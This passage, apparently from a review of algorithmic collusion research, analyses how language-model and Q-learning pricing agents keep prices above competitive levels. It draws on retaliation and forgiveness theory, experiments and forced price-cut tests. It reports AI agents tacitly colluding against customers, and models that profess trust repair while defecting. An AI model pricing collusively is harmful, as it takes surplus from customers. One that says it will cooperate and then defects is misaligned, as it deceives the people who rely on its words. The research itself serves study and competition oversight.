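The effect also varies by model. Keppo and colleagues repeated the test with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, using five runs per condition. Unequal data lowered the average price from 2.31 to 2.09, or from 57 to 42 percent above the competitive level. Both prices are above the monopoly price of 1.92, so lowering them toward that level raises profit. If both sellers charged the average, each would have earned about 0.32 per period with unequal data and 0.24 with equal data, which is hard to describe as a weaker cartel. An instruction to avoid collusion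 had a much larger effect, lowering the price between two patient agents to 1.04, just above cost.

### More sellers and mixed algorithms

Stigler's argument suggests that collusion should get harder as the number of sellers grows, partly because a cheater can take a little from each of many rivals. Keppo and colleagues tested this with two to five patient DeepSeek agents, all with full access to past prices. They measured every result against 1.47, the competitive price with two sellers. But in this market the competitive price falls to 1.37, 1.33 and 1.31 with three, four and five sellers, while the monopoly price rises to 2.00, 2.05 and 2.10. The last column below shows the price index recalculated with the right benchmarks for each market.

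| Sellers | Price | Rounds until prices agreed | Percent above 1.47 | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 195 | 22 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 208 | 36 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 542 | 11 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.51 | No agreement by 1,000 | 3 | 0.26 |

Three sellers did better than two and charged exactly the monopoly price, though they may have landed on it because it is a round number. The drop at four and five sellers fits the theory, but the five sellers were still a quarter of the way to the monopoly price. The 1.51 in the table is the average of the lowest price in each market's final period. The agreement test is also harder to pass with more sellers, because one outlier is enough to fail it.

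Pairing a DeepSeek agent with a Q-learning agent had a stronger effect. The Q-learning agents had trained against copies of themselves. The lower of the two final prices averaged 1.51 when the experimenters froze what the Q-learning agent had learned, and 1.58 when they let it keep learning. Neither kind of pair ever met the agreement test. Keppo and colleagues classify both results as "low" collusion, but 1.58 is no lower than the average price in the unequal-data condition, which they classify as "medium".

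Both agents in these mixed pairs saw every price, so poor visibility can't explain the instability. Keppo and colleagues suggest that the Q-learning agent couldn't interpret a steady high price as an offer to cooperate. The frozen agent had also learned its responses to a very different opponent, which may have contributed. A difference in size between two language models caused much less instability. Agents with 32 billion and 14 billion parameters settled at 1.78, though this took them 458 rounds.

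### What the agent gets to read

Bichler and colleagues found that agents reading raw histories charged much more than agents reading summaries in a market for identical goods, where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Each unit costs 0.10 to supply, and buyers will pay up to 0.36. Against copies of themselves, the history readers charged an average of 0.32 and the summary readers 0.11, which is within the competitive range. Customers kept 15 percent of the available surplus when buying from the history readers and 95 percent when buying from the summary readers.

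These two setups differ in several other ways:

| | Period-by-period history | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's past prices | Visible | Hidden |
| Output | One price | Probabilities over 21 prices |
| New decision | Every period | Every 25 periods |
| Periods covered by the history | 100 | 75 |
| Instructions | Put long-run profit first | Neutral |

The instructions are probably not the main cause, because a second summary-based setup used the profit-focused prompt, decided every 50 periods and also ended at 0.11. To separate the other factors, Bichler and colleagues returned to the logit duopoly and changed the first setup piece by piece, running each version five times. The unchanged agents had a price index of 0.97. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price left it high, at 1.07. Hiding the rival's prices lowered it to 0.56, and replacing the history with a summary lowered it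 to 0.53. Making both changes lowered it to 0.31, and the full summary-based setup gave 0.14.

The 0.56 is the least certain of these figures, since individual runs ranged from about 0.25 to 0.93. Hiding prices doesn't reliably prevent high prices. In some of the mixed markets that Bichler and colleagues tested, prices stayed high even though the agents couldn't see each other's. The summary had a more consistent effect, with all five runs below the range of the unchanged agents.

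The summary version still shows the rival's prices, but only as averages. It groups past periods by the agent's own price and reports the rival's average price for each group, which removes the order of events. An agent can see that its rival charged less on average when the agent itself charged 1.80, but not whether the rival changed its price first, or when. This makes it hard to recognize a price cut as a defection or to see whether retaliation worked.

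Slower decisions had no such effect. Agents that kept the full history but could change their price only every 50 periods had an index of about 1.00. If they had discounted at δ = 0.95 per period, a 50-period delay would have been far too long for punishment to deter cheating in the logit duopoly. But their prompt mentioned only long-run profit, and the measurement covers only two decisions per agent, so the result is weak evidence against the theory.

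The agents' notes changed along with their prices. Agents with full histories and visible rival prices discussed the rival in at least 96 percent of their notes, for instance its likely response or the risk of a price war, compared with at most 6 percent when they had summaries and rival prices were hidden. An agent's notes may not reflect what actually drives its choices.

None of these experiments forced a price cut to see whether the rival would respond, so they show that information affects prices but not that it does so through punishment. They also show that detection depends as much on the market and the interface as on the agent. Bichler and colleagues kept the language model, instructions and market the same, and lowered the price index from 0.97 to 0.31 by changing only what the agent could read.

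A reciprocity score from a standard dilemma game describes how an agent behaves when detection is perfect, because the game reports the other player's move after every round and allows only two moves. This limits what the score can predict. Two shops could use the same agent, but one might give it hourly competitor prices and the other a weekly sales summary. The agent could then respond to a rival's price cut within the day at the first shop and miss it at the second.

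## How retaliation makes a price cut unprofitable

A firm that notices a rival's price cut can return to the competitive price permanently or for a few periods, match the cut, or go below it. The cost to each firm depends on the response. As with the grim trigger, the retaliation must make the cut unprofitable, and the punishing firm must still want to retaliate once the cut has happened.

### Punishment for a fixed number of periods

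The grim trigger punishes forever, but Osborne shows that a much shorter punishment can be enough. In his version, a player answers a defection by defecting for $k$ rounds, whatever the other player does in the meantime, and then cooperates again. With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the defector gains 2 points once and loses 2 points in each of the $k$ rounds, so cooperation holds if

$$\delta + \delta^2 + \dots + \delta^k \;\ge\; 1.$$

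A single round of punishment never deters, because 2 points lost next round are worth less than 2 points gained now. Two rounds deter if δ is at least 0.62, and three if it is at least 0.54. Longer punishments lower the threshold towards 0.50, which is the threshold for the grim trigger.

### Tit-for-tat in the dilemma

Tit-for-tat can also end its retaliation after one round, yet it deters patient players because it cooperates again only after the defector has cooperated. A defector who cooperates during the retaliation gets 0 for that round. Under a fixed one-round punishment, the defector can keep defecting, collect 1 point, and still have the other player cooperate in the next round.

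The textbook chapter *Direct Reciprocity* treats tit-for-tat as a "reactive strategy", which is defined by the probability of cooperating after the other player cooperated and the probability of cooperating after the other player defected. For tit-for-tat these are 1 and 0, so its reciprocity is 1, the highest possible value.

There are two ways to exploit a tit-for-tat player. One is to defect in every round, which earns the same as it would against a grim trigger and fails if δ is at least 0.5. The other is to alternate, defecting in one round and cooperating in the next. The alternating player gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, and cooperation is at least as good if

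$$\frac{R}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; \frac{T+\delta S}{1-\delta^2}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \delta \;\ge\; \frac{T-R}{R-S},$$

where S is the sucker payoff. With the usual numbers this is 2/3. At δ = 0.6, for instance, steady cooperation is worth 7.5 and permanent defection 6.5, but alternating is worth 7.8. A pair of tit-for-tat players therefore needs more patience than a pair using the grim trigger. In general, δ has to reach the larger of the two thresholds.

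It is less clear that a tit-for-tat player would want to retaliate. Suppose that two players both use tit-for-tat and one of them defects once. In the next round the victim defects, while the original defector goes back to cooperating. The two then keep taking turns defecting, and the victim gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. If the victim ignored the defection instead, both would get 3 in every round. Retaliating is the better choice only if δ is at most 2/3, whereas deterrence requires δ to be at least 2/3. At δ = 0.95, retaliating is worth about 51 points to the victim and ignoring the defection is worth 60.

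At exactly δ = 2/3 the victim is indifferent, but if both players defect in the same round, tit-for-tat keeps them defecting forever, even though either could do better by cooperating once. So with these payoffs, two tit-for-tat players are in a Nash equilibrium whenever δ is at least 2/3, but the equilibrium is never subgame perfect. A defector who expects the victim to think ahead has little reason to fear retaliation. This matters less if the victim is a program with a fixed rule, which will retaliate whether or not doing so raises its payoff.

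### Punishing a failure to punish

Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, treated credibility more systematically. He described the players' combined strategies as an initial path of play plus a set of punishment paths. A punishment path begins when a player departs from the initial path or from a punishment already under way, so a player who fails to punish is punished too. An optimal penal code is a set of the harshest punishments that every player still prefers to carry out.

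A simple code of this kind, slightly milder than the harshest one, works well in the logit duopoly. After any departure from the monopoly price of 1.925, both firms charge their unit cost of 1.00 for one period, earning nothing, and then return to 1.925. If either firm charges a different price during the punishment period, that period starts again.

Each firm faces two temptations:

- At the monopoly price, the best cut gains 0.074 now and costs 0.337 in the next period, so the code deters it if δ is at least 0.22.
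- During the punishment, a firm could raise its price to about 1.32 and earn 0.069 from customers who prefer its product. But this delays the return to monopoly profits by a period, so it pays only if δ is below about 0.20.

The code therefore sustains the monopoly price at any δ of at least 0.22, while the threat of permanent competitive pricing requires at least 0.39. One very bad period deters an impatient firm more than an endless series of mediocre ones, because the firm gives little weight to distant losses.

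*Optimal Penal Codes in Price-Setting Supergames with Capacity Constraints* (1987) extends the approach to firms that can serve only a limited number of customers. Credible punishments can reduce each firm's profit to its security level, the profit it can guarantee itself whatever its rivals do.

Like Green and Porter's price wars, these codes require a lot of coordination, and the firm that cheated has to help carry out its own punishment. Two sellers who see only each other's prices would have to work out the scheme from those prices, and either could easily mistake the other's sudden price cut to cost for an attempt to drive it out of business.

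### Copying a price cut

Tit-for-tat, which in pricing means charging whatever the rival charged last period, is much easier to coordinate. If the two logit firms could choose only between the competitive and monopoly prices, this rule would sustain the monopoly price at any δ above 0.21, the same threshold as for the grim trigger. But real firms can cut their prices by any amount, and under tit-for-tat a smaller cut brings a smaller retaliation.

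Consider a firm that cuts its price from 1.925 to 1.66, the most profitable price for a single period, and then goes back up. It gains 0.074 in the first period. In the second, it charges 1.925 while the rival charges 1.66, and it earns 0.201 instead of 0.337, a loss of 0.137. The cut fails to pay if

$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{0.0742}{0.1367} \approx 0.54.$$

Smaller cuts are harder to deter. A firm that cuts its price by 0.01 gains 0.00488 and loses 0.00495 a period later, so copying deters the cut only if δ is at least 0.985, which is above the experiments' usual 0.95.

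The threshold for δ approaches 1 as the cut gets smaller. The monopoly price maximizes joint profit, so a tiny equal change in both prices leaves each firm's profit unchanged. The effects of a firm's own price and its rival's price on its profit must therefore cancel. In the logit duopoly, each effect has a size of about 0.49 per unit of price. A tiny cut of ε raises the firm's profit by about 0.49ε now, and the rival's matching cut lowers it by about 0.49ε one period later, when profit counts for only δ times as much. The net gain, about $0.49\,\varepsilon\,(1-\delta)$, is positive for any δ below 1.

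A firm can gain even more by keeping the lower price. Profit is nearly flat around the monopoly price, so each firm loses very little when both charge slightly less. At δ = 0.95, a permanent cut of 0.02 gains about 0.004 in present value, compared with at most 0.0002 for a small cut that lasts one period.

These gains are small, with even 0.004 only a little over 1 percent of one period's profit, and a real firm might not notice them or bother to pursue them. But because of them, the monopoly price is not an equilibrium when firms simply copy each other. The grim trigger avoids this problem because it punishes a cut of 0.01 as harshly as a cut of 0.26. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, found the same weakness when they trained language-model agents that learned to match cuts. Pairs of these agents deterred large cuts but not small ones.

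### The highest price that matching can defend

*Tacit collusion with price-matching punishments* (Lu and Wright, 2010) studied a closely related strategy in which, roughly, every firm matches the lowest price that anyone charged in the previous period. After a cut, the firms stay at the lower price instead of taking turns undercutting each other. Under certain conditions this strategy is subgame perfect, so it avoids tit-for-tat's credibility problem. But the highest price it can sustain is always below the monopoly price.

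In the logit duopoly one can find that price by setting the gain from a tiny cut equal to δ times the loss from a matching cut. This gives a markup over cost of

$$p - 1 = \frac{\mu}{1-(1+\delta)\,q},$$

where $q$ is each firm's sales when both charge $p$. At δ = 0 this is the competitive markup, and at δ = 1 it is the monopoly markup. At δ = 0.5 the highest price is about 1.71, or 0.53 on the price index, although the grim trigger could sustain the full monopoly price at that δ. At δ = 0.95 it is about 1.91, or 0.96 on the index. For very patient firms, then, the limits of price matching hardly help customers, at least in this market.

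Punishments harsher than matching matter more when products are close substitutes. *Collusive Price Rigidity under Price-Matching Punishments* (Garrod, 2012) notes that matching can't sustain any collusive price when products are identical. A firm that cuts its price slightly wins the whole market for one period, and afterwards the two firms share it at almost the old price. The cheater therefore gains half the monopoly profit and loses almost nothing. With identical products, the grim trigger can still sustain the monopoly price if δ is at least 0.5.

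Matching also fails to deter a price cut when prices are about to fall anyway. In Garrod's model, unit costs switch between a high and a low level. Suppose costs are high today and will be low from tomorrow on, so the firms expect to charge less then. A firm that cuts to tomorrow's price today loses nothing later, because its rival would have charged that price anyway. If the two cost levels are close enough, the firms may therefore do best to charge the same price at both. Economists have long suspected that tacit collusion and unusually steady prices go together, and this is one way that could happen.

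Despite these limits, there is some evidence that firms match price cuts. Garrod cites Margaret Slade's work on a 1983 price war between petrol stations in Vancouver, where stations largely matched each other's prices with a lag. Slade found more support for small punishments of small cuts than for a return to the competitive price. *Punishment strategies in repeated games* (Wright, 2013) reports an experiment in which 100 pairs of people played a pricing game over the internet and sometimes had to state how they would respond to each possible price. Between 90 and 95 percent of them initially punished a cut less harshly than a grim trigger would, and they punished larger cuts more. Players who used tit-for-tat went on to earn the most. The harshest credible punishment therefore poorly predicts how people respond to a cut, even if it is the right benchmark for how much collusion they could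 sustain.

### Following a cut without punishing it

A firm that cuts its price after a rival does may be competing normally rather than retaliating. When a rival becomes cheaper, the firm loses customers, and a lower price is usually its best response even if it cares only about current profit. An observer who sees one firm cut its price after another could therefore be seeing either ordinary competition or a cartel punishing a cheater.

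The best-response baseline measures how much of a rival's price cut a firm would follow if it maximized only single-period profit. It is the change in the firm's most profitable price divided by the size of the rival's cut. In the logit duopoly, a rival's cut from 1.925 to 1.66 lowers the best response from 1.66 to about 1.55, which gives a baseline of 0.41, compared with 1 for exact copying. Tran and Yu calculate that the best response moves by 0.36 to 0.44 for each unit change in the rival's price between the competitive and monopoly prices, and by less above the monopoly price.

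Only the part of a response above the baseline is evidence of punishment. A firm that matches a price cut in full goes well beyond ordinary competition, while one that follows 40 percent of it may only be protecting its current sales. The smaller response would also be too weak to protect the monopoly price. If the rival in the earlier example responded to the cut to 1.66 by lowering its price by only 0.11, to about 1.82, for one period, the cheater would lose about 0.055 after gaining 0.074, so the cut would be profitable at any δ.

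The baseline also makes market behaviour harder to compare with behaviour in the dilemma. A player in the dilemma who cares only about the current round defects whatever the other player did, so its reciprocity is 0, but a firm with the same motive partly matches every price cut and so looks somewhat reciprocal. Any measure of reciprocity in pricing has to subtract this ordinary response.

### Why retaliation in the dilemma doesn't fix the price

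How patient the players must be depends on the form of retaliation, and the forms rank differently in the dilemma and the market. The table gives the lowest δ at which each form sustains cooperation in the 5-3-1-0 dilemma and the monopoly price in the logit duopoly. "Competitive play" means mutual defection in the dilemma and the competitive price in the market.

| Response | Dilemma | Monopoly price |
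|---|---|---|
| Competitive play for one period | None below 1 | 0.65 |
| Competitive play for two periods | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Competitive play forever | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.67 | None below 1 |
| One period at cost, restarted after any departure | Not available | 0.22 |

The last response isn't available in the dilemma because no move there is harsher than defection. Under each of the other four, a player answers a first defection by defecting in the next round. An experimenter who recorded only that reply would rate all four as equally retaliatory, although one can't sustain the monopoly price at any δ and another can sustain it at δ = 0.39.

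An agent that always plays tit-for-tat in the dilemma might still respond to price cuts in many ways. Suppose it answers a price cut with one half as large. The highest price it can defend then comes from the same calculation as for full matching, with δ/2 in place of δ. At δ = 0.95 this price is about 1.70, halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices, compared with 1.91 for an agent that matches cuts in full. Both agents would play the dilemma the same way, because it allows only one size of defection and one size of reply.

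## Forgiveness and the return to high prices

A seller may cut its price by mistake, for example because its pricing agent reads a faulty data feed or an employee types 1.29 instead of 1.92. A rival that retaliates then starts a price war over an error. Whether the sellers return to the high price depends on how readily they forgive.

Write $p$ and $q$ for the two probabilities that define a reactive strategy: $p$ for cooperating after the other player cooperated, and $q$ for cooperating after a defection. Forgiveness is $q$, and reciprocity is $p-q$. Tit-for-tat is (1, 0). Always cooperating is (1, 1) and always defecting is (0, 0), so both have a reciprocity of 0. (Terms vary. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, call $p$ alone "reciprocity" and $p-q$ the "degree of reciprocity".)

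### What mistakes do to tit-for-tat

Suppose that each move has a small probability ε of coming out as the opposite of what the player intended. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate until one of them slips, and then they take turns defecting. The next slip is equally likely to restore mutual cooperation or to start a run of mutual defection, which lasts until someone slips again. *Direct Reciprocity* gives a formula for long-run play between two reactive players. If both use the same strategy, the share of moves that are cooperative is

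$$s = \frac{q}{1-p+q}.$$

Slips turn tit-for-tat from (1, 0) into (1 − ε, ε), so $s$ = ε/(2ε) = 1/2, however small ε is. Rarer slips only make each phase last longer. The pair spends equal time in each of the four outcomes, so each player averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points instead of 3. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (Mahadew and Shock, 2026) reports that Molander showed in 1985 that tit-for-tat collapses under arbitrarily small error rates.

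Sellers would have the same problem. If the two logit firms could charge only the competitive or the monopoly price and both used tit-for-tat, rare mistakes would bring their average price index down to 0.5. They would keep only about a third of the extra profit from collusion.

Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after cooperation and cooperates with probability $q$ after a defection. With $q$ = 1/3, a mistaken defection leads to two more defections on average before one of the players responds to a defection by cooperating. If 1 percent of moves go wrong, the players cooperate 97 percent of the time and each averages 2.97 points per round.

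### The ceiling on forgiveness

A player who forgives too often invites defection. Suppose that one player uses generous tit-for-tat and the other defects once, then goes back to cooperating. The defector gains T − R immediately. In the next round the generous player retaliates with probability $1-q$, which costs the defector R − S. The defection doesn't pay if

$$T-R \;\le\; \delta(1-q)(R-S), \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q \;\le\; 1-\frac{T-R}{\delta(R-S)}.$$

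With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the ceiling on forgiveness is zero at δ = 2/3, the lowest δ at which tit-for-tat itself deters defection. It rises to about 0.26 at δ = 0.9 and approaches 1/3 as δ approaches 1. The ceiling for deterring permanent defection is higher, at 0.44 when δ = 0.9, because T − P replaces R − S in the formula.

The table shows both sides of the trade-off for pairs with $p$ = 1. The middle columns assume that 1 percent of moves go wrong. The last column gives the net gain from one deliberate defection at δ = 0.9, ignoring slips.

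| Forgiveness ($q$) | Share of cooperative moves | Average payoff | Gain from defecting once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.25 | −0.70 |
| 0.05 | 86% | 2.83 | −0.57 |
| 0.10 | 92% | 2.91 | −0.43 |
| 0.25 | 96% | 2.96 | −0.03 |
| 0.33 | 97% | 2.97 | +0.20 |
| 0.50 | 98% | 2.98 | +0.65 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few percentage points of forgiveness. The share of cooperative moves is roughly $q/(q+ε)$, so it is high when the forgiveness rate $q$ is much larger than the error rate $ε$. When mistakes are rare, $q$ can meet this condition and still be well below the ceiling.

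Retaliation is also more credible at the ceiling than under ordinary tit-for-tat. A single defection against a player at the ceiling breaks even, so a victim loses nothing by retaliating. Retaliation is still not fully credible, because after a round of mutual defection each player would do better to cooperate at once.

When $p$ is 1, a ceiling on forgiveness also sets a floor on reciprocity, which here is 0.74 at δ = 0.9. Wolfe and Plotkin use a simpler dilemma without discounting, in which cooperating costs a player $c$ and gives the other $b$. Cooperating then raises a player's payoff only if the partner's $p-q$ exceeds $c/b$. They simulated 2,500 learners who repeatedly adjusted $p$ and $q$ to raise their own payoffs, with $b = 2c$. The learners ended up always defecting when they all learned at the same speed, but moved towards generous tit-for-tat when their speeds varied. As average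 forgiveness approached the ceiling, some learners began to exploit the others' forgiveness by cooperating less, and most of the others became less forgiving in response.

### How long a price war should last

A cartel in a noisy market faces the same trade-off when it sets the length of its price wars, and it does best with the shortest war that still deters defection. In the earlier version of Green and Porter's scheme for the dilemma, cooperation was worth 53.6 points to each player with ten-round wars and 47 with permanent ones. If a defection triggers a war half the time, a three-round war is enough to deter it and raises the value of cooperation to 57.5. If a defection triggers a war only 20 percent of the time, the war has to last nine rounds. Below about 10 percent, even a permanent war doesn't deter defection.

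Under a rule like Lu and Wright's, in which each firm charges the lowest price from the previous period, a mistaken cut lowers prices permanently, and further mistakes can only lower them more. To restore high prices, at least one firm has to raise its price before it knows that the other will follow.

How forgiving a cartel can be also depends on the market. If a seller in the logit duopoly forgives each price cut with probability $q$, and otherwise charges the competitive price for one period, then at δ = 0.9 the other seller has no reason to undercut the monopoly price as long as $q$ is below about 0.6. This limit is more than twice the one in the prisoner's dilemma, because retaliation in this market costs the cheater far more than the price cut gained.

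### How people respond when moves can go wrong

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had 384 people play repeated dilemmas in which a computer reversed some of their moves. The game continued after each round with probability 7/8. In the main treatments, each intended move had a 1/8 chance of being reversed. Players knew these odds but saw only the other player's actual move, not the intended one.

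The experiment separated two kinds of tolerance that a single $q$ combines. Leniency means continuing to cooperate after a partner's first defection. Forgiveness, in the experiment's narrower sense, means going back to cooperation after punishing. When cooperating gave the other player four times what it cost, both were more common with errors than without:

| Error rate | Cooperated after a first defection | Returned to cooperation after punishing |
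|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 19% |
| 1/16 | 77% | 47% |
| 1/8 | 66% | 32% |

Tolerance was also a good strategy at the highest error rate. Tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have earned 29.7 points per game against the mix of strategies that people used, compared with 29.0 for tit-for-tat, 24.0 for the grim trigger and 21.0 for constant defection. Opening with a defection and relying on others' leniency would have earned 0.2 percent more than tit-for-two-tats, but this strategy didn't appear in the data. When cooperation gave the other player only 1.5 times what the cooperator gave up, however, constant defection earned the most.

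People seem to have been lenient for strategic reasons. Many said afterwards that they had assumed the first defection was an error, and the amount they gave away in a separate money-sharing task didn't predict their leniency. FORRT's atlas of replications lists one repeat of the experiment in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, a successful one by Camerer and colleagues in 2016.

Giving others the benefit of the doubt can also fail. Mahadew and Shock built agents that estimate whether a defection was deliberate. By their formula, an agent that judges one defection at a time should attribute it to error only if it was already more than $1-ε$ confident that the other meant to cooperate, where $ε$ is the error rate. At a 5 percent error rate, it would have to be more than 95 percent confident. Their agents looked further ahead, and pairs of them cooperated well at that rate. But when the error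 rate reached 15 percent, mutual cooperation fell to about 25 percent of rounds, because each agent's mistaken retaliation confirmed the other's suspicions. Cooperation did not collapse when the agents played a fixed tit-for-tat player.

### Language models after a defection

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) paired GPT-4 with a program that defected in the first of ten rounds and cooperated in the rest. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the defection. Renaming or reordering the options made little difference, but GPT-4 resumed cooperating when told that the other player could make mistakes.

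Forgiveness earned fewer points in this test because the program would have cooperated whatever GPT-4 did, so defecting earned 10 points per round and cooperating earned 8. The result is also specific to GPT-4, and the other models in the study were of a similar age or older. Even among older models, *Nicer than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2025) found Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 especially forgiving towards opponents that defected less than 30 percent of the time.

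In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with the 5-3-1-0 payoffs. They asked each model 50 times what it would do after each possible outcome of the previous round. If the model had cooperated and the other player had defected, four of the five models never cooperated next, while Llama 3.3 cooperated 13 times out of 50, a forgiveness of 0.26. After mutual defection, Claude Sonnet 4 always cooperated, Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated 21 times and GPT-4o never did.

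These answers imply that the models would recover very differently from a single slip. Two copies of GPT-4o would almost never return to cooperation. Two copies of Gemini would fall into mutual defection and take another eight or nine rounds, on average, to get out. Two copies of Claude would take turns defecting until another slip reset them. Their long-run average would be 2.75 points if slips are rare. In a price war both sellers are charging low prices, so how an agent responds to mutual defection may matter more than whether it excuses a lone price cut.

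The answers also depend heavily on the setup. When Pal and colleagues added a sentence giving the probability that the game would end after each round, Llama 3.3 switched to the grim trigger, even at a probability of 1 percent. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that the same model kept cooperating after early defections to repair trust. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) found that Llama 3.3 cooperated 22 percent of the time after a defection and only 14 percent after cooperation, the reverse of reciprocity.

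In theory, players should forgive less when the game is likely to end sooner. With the usual payoffs, the highest probability of forgiving a defection that still deters defection falls from 0.26 to 0.11 when the chance of the game ending after each round rises from 10 to 25 percent. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this change lowered a Gemini model's rate of cooperating after being exploited from 3.4 to 1.7 percent, while an OpenAI model became more forgiving.

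There is less evidence from markets. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), a language-model agent and a rival each chose how much to produce. When the experimenters forced the rival to raise its output to 5.625 units, the agent produced 5.0, the competitive quantity. The agent returned to the collusive 3.75 as soon as they cut the rival's output to 2.5. This is quick forgiveness, but it comes from a single run, and it followed a cut that took the rival's output well below its collusive share.

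Reading what agents write is a poor substitute for watching what they do. *From Apology to Action* (2026) found that language models often said they intended to rebuild cooperation and then defected again. Some used the language of trust repair to recommend the option that was actually defection.

### What a single score hides

An agent needs a high $p$ and a moderate $q$ to hold a cartel together through noise, and $p-q$ alone can't show whether it has them. Affonso measured both probabilities for 25 models. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 77.5 percent of the time after cooperation ($p$) and 2.8 percent after defection ($q$), for a reciprocity of 0.75. Generous tit-for-tat with $q$ = 0.25 has the same reciprocity. But the long-run formula gives 11 percent cooperation for a pair with Gemini's probabilities and 96 percent for a generous pair when 1 percent of its moves go wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 had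 a higher reciprocity than either, at 0.88, but the formula gives only 38 percent cooperation for a pair with its probabilities (92.8 and 4.5 percent).

These percentages show that ranking agents by reciprocity alone can put a pair that would soon fall into a price war above a pair that could keep prices high for years. They don't predict how the models would play against copies of themselves, because Affonso pooled results from several games with a known last round, and the opponents included programs that always defect, which a sensible player soon stops forgiving.

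## Forced price cuts as a test of collusion among Q-learning agents

If two pricing agents had learned both to retaliate and to forgive, a single price cut would reveal it. The rival would cut its price too, the agent that cut first would lose money, and both prices would then climb back. Calvano and colleagues found this pattern when they forced one of two trained Q-learning agents to cut its price. Later researchers have mostly found it too, but they disagree about what causes it.

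### The original experiment

Calvano and colleagues trained 1,000 pairs of agents. In nearly every case, training continued until neither agent's preferred price in any situation had changed for 100,000 periods. The researchers then fixed both lookup tables and, for one period, forced one agent to charge the price that would earn it the most in that period given the rival's usual price. The rival kept following its own table, and the first agent returned to its table in the next period.

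Among pairs that had settled on the same price, the most common price was 1.78. When one agent was forced to cut its price from that level, its rival dropped to about 1.54, and prices usually recovered within five to seven periods. The cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases, typically reducing the discounted profit of the agent that made it by 3 to 4 percent. The agents never used a grim trigger. Such a strategy could hardly have lasted through training, because the agents keep trying random prices and the first such experiment would have set off permanent punishment.

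Calvano and colleagues had other reasons to call this punishment. Across different learning settings, harsher responses went with higher profits (a correlation of 0.76). The agents also priced almost competitively when punishment couldn't work. At δ = 0.35, just below the grim-trigger threshold for the monopoly price, they captured 16 percent of the monopolist's extra profit, compared with 85 percent at δ = 0.95. Rounding to the nearest available price could explain most of that 16 percent.

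They also pointed to the agents' response to small price cuts. When they forced one agent to cut its price from 1.78 to 1.74, both agents charged about 1.55 in the next period. They argued that this overshoot makes sense as part of a punishment, but shouldn't happen in a system that simply drifts back to its resting point after a disturbance.

The interpretation matters for policy because a learned punishment scheme would be more durable than high prices that came from poor learning. Calvano and colleagues thought their result should worry competition authorities. They also saw an opportunity, since an authority can subpoena a pricing algorithm and test it in a simulated market, but can't test a human manager that way.

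### Price rises also start price wars

Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, observed that price increases also lead to price wars, so the agents' response is less specific than a punishment for undercutting. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same when they trained 1,024 new pairs of agents in Calvano and colleagues' market. After they forced one agent up to the monopoly price, the rival's price fell from about 1.78 to 1.51, with some drop in 960 of the pairs.

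If one firm in this market raises its price from 1.78 to 1.93 and its rival doesn't, the firm's own profit for the period falls from about 0.32 to 0.26 and the rival's rises from 0.32 to about 0.40. The rival responds with a price war, even though the higher price helped it and firms don't need to be deterred from raising prices alone.

This doesn't rule out punishment, because under a penal code like Abreu's, firms can punish any departure from the agreed path, including a generous one. Epivent and Lambin accept that such behaviour is possible in equilibrium, but it looks unlike what economists know of human cartels. They also found that agents may settle on outcomes worse than competition and penalize moves away from them, which no cartel would want to do. In a conference abstract, Lambin goes further, arguing that the apparent punishment schemes are spurious and have led to misguided policy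 recommendations.

### A price war without a punishment scheme

Firms can respond to a forced price cut exactly as colluding firms would, even when their strategies aren't an equilibrium. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) showed this in *Artificial Collusion* with two firms, A and B, that can charge only the competitive or the monopoly price. Both firms charge the competitive price for one period after A alone undercuts, and the monopoly price in all other cases.

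Suppose an experimenter forces A to cut its price. B cuts its price in the next period, A keeps its price low, and then both return to the monopoly price. A loses money overall if δ is above 0.27. This is the published pattern. But B could undercut A in every period without any response and earn 9 percent more, so the high price is not an equilibrium.

In this example, forcing B to cut would have exposed the problem immediately. A market with 15 prices has many more possible deviations. Den Boer and colleagues could check all 256 pairs of strategies in the two-price market, but the number of pairs in the 15-price market has 530 digits.

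Den Boer and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations with two prices. In 41 percent, both agents learned win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy that cooperates after both players made the same move and defects otherwise. If one agent undercuts, both defect in the next period and then cooperate again. This is a real punishment scheme, and *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) reports that the most successful Q-learning agents in another simplified market learned it too. Another 2 percent of the pairs learned the grim trigger. But 53 percent weren't in any equilibrium, and across all simulations both agents charged the high price about 75 percent of the time. Many of the high prices therefore came from pairs that weren't in a collusive equilibrium.

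Den Boer and colleagues also question the assumption that a competent firm would keep using Q-learning. At δ = 0.95, all profit after the first 165 periods makes up less than 0.1 percent of the total value, while the agents need hundreds of thousands of periods to settle. Other algorithms can also beat it. At δ = 0.9999, two Q-learning agents each captured 49 percent of the monopolist's extra profit. When one of them faced Exp3, a well-known learning algorithm that ignores rivals' past prices, Exp3 captured 62 percent and Q-learning 26 percent. (Most of the available prices are above the competitive level, so even random pricing captures about half.)

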